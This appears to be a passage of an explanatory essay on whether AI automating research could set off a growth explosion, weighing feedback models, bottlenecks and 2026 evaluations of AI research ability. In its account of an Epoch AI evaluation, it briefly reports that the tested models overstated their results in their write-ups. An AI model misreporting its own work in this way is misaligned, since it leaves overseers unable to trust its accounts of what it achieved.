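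| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | just over 100% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| Everywhere | about 7.5f | 13% |

In the last row, the economic feedback adds about 1.5f. AI that does a share f of ordinary work directly raises output by f percent. AI that does the same share of general research raises output by f ÷ 3.1 percent, rising to nearly f ÷ 2 percent once the richer economy has built more machines and factories.

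Even if AI fully automated software research, that research on its own would produce only exponential growth. The growth rate would fall over time if β were slightly higher, and rise if it were slightly lower.

The thresholds are low almost entirely because of chips, whose β comes from the decades of Moore's law. If that β rose to 1 as chips approached physical limits, the threshold for software and chip research together would rise from 17% to 50%. Just above a threshold, growth also accelerates so slowly that people might not notice for a long time.

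In 2019, Alexander would probably have doubted thresholds this low. A commenter on *1960* predicted that AI would help researchers long before it replaced them, and Alexander replied that this might not be enough for hyperbolic growth. He wrote that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, a second AI won't triple it. In the formula above, when AI does 20% of the tasks, every doubling of AI labour raises research effort by 15%, so the gains never run out. If Alexander is right that they do run out, partial automation can't cause an explosion.

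We can also use the formula to test his main claim in that essay, that turning money into researchers is enough. Suppose AI does all general research, but AI software and chips stop improving, so the only way to get more AI labour is to spend more money. With a β of 3.1, 1% more AI labour raises output by only about half a percent, and growth slows. But if Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of that β reflects the falling ability of human recruits, which doesn't apply to AI because its copies are all equally able. With their corrected β of 0.93, the same increase in AI labour raises output by about 1.6%, and money alone is enough. The case for Alexander's version of the loop therefore depends on a correction based largely on one estimate.

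Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, chip research 0.25 and the economic feedback a little under 0.1, so the small amount of automation elsewhere pushes the sum above the threshold. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is more useful as evidence that growth could speed up within years instead of decades than as a forecast of where growth would end. The simulation's most demanding assumption is that AI does all software research from the start.

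### Do the straight lines hold?

In May 2026, Alexander defended trend lines again in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts exponential and then flattens. People often dismiss forecasts of powerful AI by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Alexander agrees, but replies that this doesn't help predict when an exponential will flatten. United Nations forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

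His favourite example involves METR, an AI evaluation organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted other curves to the data and argued that progress was about to level off. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day as the paper, and both kept to the exponential trend.

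Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for trends that nobody understands. It holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so it is seven years old and would last about seven more. Under the distribution he assumes, the chance that a seven-year-old trend survives another t years is 7 ÷ (7 + t). This gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least seven more.

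This is a reasonable reply to anyone who announces a plateau without giving a reason. But Lindy's Law only estimates how long a trend will last, not which way it will turn afterwards. Alexander says that understanding the process is better than using the rule, and the feedback model offers some understanding. Past progress in AI relied on rapid growth in computing power and the number of researchers. If AI takes over the research, the trend could bend upwards instead of flattening.

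Any such acceleration would be the first part of a sigmoid, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given amount of hardware can do. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent beings possible.

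## What could prevent an explosion, and what has been observed so far?

Software may have plenty of room to improve beyond human ability, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will get there quickly. One of his main reasons is that new ideas get harder to find, which Alexander also argued in 2018.

### Ideas get harder for AI too

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take much longer. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity. He argues that handing the work to AI won't help, because good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. Even a small decline in productivity becomes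 very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

This is true but incomplete. Thorstad himself notes that falling research productivity means a *fixed* amount of research yields less. In the feedback loop, the amount of research grows, and that growth compounds too. If each doubling of software efficiency takes one and a half times as much work as the last, then after ten doublings the next takes 58 times as much work as the first, but 1,024 times as many AIs are available to do it. If diminishing returns are steep enough, the loop slows down instead, so the objection needs an estimate of β to succeed. Thorstad's chip example weakens his case, because chips have the lowest β of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

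His point about physical limits is better. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so the low β of the Moore's law decades may not last. He also stresses that an explosion requires fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A few years of data on AI software can't establish that β stays low over such a range. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that it is a strong assumption that such growth can be sustained, but add that nobody knows where frictions would begin to slow it.

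Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This counts against the claim he mainly disputes, that AI will become orders of magnitude more *intelligent* than people. These results matter less for the loop described above, which requires only a growing number of AIs good enough to do research.

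### Tasks that stay slow

Charles Jones, one of the four economists who wrote the study Alexander discussed, expects AI to speed up growth gradually. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to do slow tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis to test, which Jones calls weak links.

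History supports his view. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on Conversable Economist, recounts that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and some inventions automated parts of research, but none visibly changed the long-run rate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the weak links. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Then

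output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at that value unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour would more than triple output.

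The same formula applies to research. The explosion thresholds in the previous section assume a σ of 1, at which extra AI labour can increase research effort without limit. Alexander suspected that there is a limit, and with a σ of 0.3 there is one. The table gives this limit as a multiple of the research effort when people do all the work.

| Share of research left to people | If people keep their old tasks | If displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks |
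|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 1.1 | × 1.4 |
| 50% | × 1.3 | × 2.7 |
| 10% | × 2.7 | × 27 |
| 1% | × 7.2 | × 720 |

Every figure is finite, so automation that stays partial can't cause an explosion on its own. But each tenfold cut in the share left to people multiplies the figures in the last column by 27, so Davidson and colleagues can reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

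Jones and Tonetti's simulations support that reply more than their subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests. In one, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the estimated gap for US private business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

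Jones and Tonetti's measure of total feedback, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion, is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. The slow economy is therefore just below the threshold, and its growth rate would climb towards 19% a year over a very long time. The data behind the 0.95 are also shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

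Weak links in the wider economy do little to prevent an explosion confined to AI research, because software could improve a thousandfold even if those weak links kept output per person almost flat.

### Too many researchers at once

Suppose that AI does all the research, so that no human task holds it back. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the speed of progress could still hit a limit. The usual formula allows for crowding, through a λ below 1, but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. This implies that, with enough researchers, any speed is possible. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes,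 because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell proposes that only so many researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. In AI research, one reason is that some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Another is coordination, since a million AIs are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Better tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, raise the limit.

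The ceiling could slow research a great deal. In Davidson's example from the previous section, 100 million AIs do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. If only a million of them could work usefully at once, the same work would take four years.

Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual result stands.
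- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version shows how little margin software has. Suppose each 1% gain in software efficiency raises the ceiling by p percent. Once the ceiling binds, growth accelerates only if λ × p is greater than β. With λ at 1 and software's β also around 1, p must be above 1, so the tools for coordinating AIs must improve faster than the AI software itself. For chips, with a β of 0.2, a p of just over 0.2 would be enough.

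Nobody knows what p is. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited progress before the ceiling did. If so, we can learn little about p from historical estimates of β and λ. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every log, but that would produce one large jump and wouldn't remove the ceiling. They also think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr. However, developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

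He proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. They could see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. Because every group starts from the same place, researchers could separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of ideas, which are mixed together in historical data.

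### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer rounds. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip and ran one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

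The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final score, however, has improved much more steadily. Relative to the expert's, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace. One possible reason is that easy improvements run out within a single project too, so a model that matches the expert early has many hours left but gains less from them.

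Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. None of the human submissions did either, which limits what this result shows about the models. The experts, like the better models, mostly combined known methods.

The tasks also came with a clean, quick measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which raised its probability of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that gains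 on one chip carry over to the huge parallel experiments of a leading lab.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI evaluation that tests invention directly. It asks models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

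This is a much harder standard than TasteVal's, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human teams with the same budget would presumably not have found it either. The test also covers only one idea. Still, the two results are reasonably consistent if AI can now do much of the experimental work in AI research but remains weak at inventing methods. Invention would then be the kind of weak link that Jones describes.

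### Has discovery sped up?

The evaluation organisation METR looked for a change in the pace of actual discoveries from January 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found the sharpest rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, to the date given |
|---|---|---|
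| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

The more serious categories generally rose less. In one database, vulnerability disclosures were 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. However, attacks can follow disclosure by months or years.

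In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, which may reflect faster writing more than faster discovery. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. That assessment is already out of date, because in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts the refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Genewein and colleagues list several other similarly ambitious results.

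METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the area that matters most for the feedback loop. It tracked seven long-running series, including the time needed to train NanoGPT, the speed of commercial planning software and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that its improvement is accelerating. AI contributed to the NanoGPT and image-recognition records, but not enough to clearly change the trend. METR cautions that AI companies may be keeping their best efficiency gains secret.

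The contrast may come partly from the use of different scales. METR counts vulnerabilities one by one, but measures most optimizations by how much better the best result has become. If ideas get harder to find, the number of discoveries can rise steeply while proportional progress stays steady. In the US data, patents rose steeply while productivity grew at a steady rate. Spending is another likely cause, since Anthropic alone committed up to $100 million in AI credits to finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Without a figure for the effort behind each series, the data can't show whether research productivity rose or fell.

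### The case of matrix multiplication

One of METR's seven series, the exponent for matrix multiplication, has since changed completely. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.8074 by 1969 and to 2.3755 by 1990. Progress then almost stopped, and six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.371339. In August 2026, METR could still write that humans had proved every improvement.

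In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November the company released a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better than 9/4, although many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and notes that the November paper formalizes the exponent in the proof checker Lean. AI lowered the exponent about 50 times as much as the previous six improvements combined. At the pace of 2010 to 2024, the same reduction would have taken about 700 years.

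This is the kind of help Alexander had in mind when he suggested AI might supply the missing researchers. It also shows that a long slowdown in human progress does not necessarily mean the limit is near, or that a different kind of researcher could not make the remaining progress. But it is a single success that people noticed because it was spectacular, and Stockfish has had no comparable leap.

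The case can't provide an estimate of β, because that would require a series of advances and the research effort behind each, and here there is only one advance. The AI may have done an enormous amount of work at ordinary productivity, or much less work at higher productivity, and the exponent would be the same either way. The exponent's fall from 2.37 to 2.25 also doesn't translate into a fixed percentage improvement, because the computation saved depends on the size of the matrices.

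The November proof rules out an exponent below 9/4, so more research can't lower it any further. Researchers can still look for faster ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, where AI had made improvements before the October result. For AI software as a whole, β depends on how quickly new lines of work like this open up as old ones run out.
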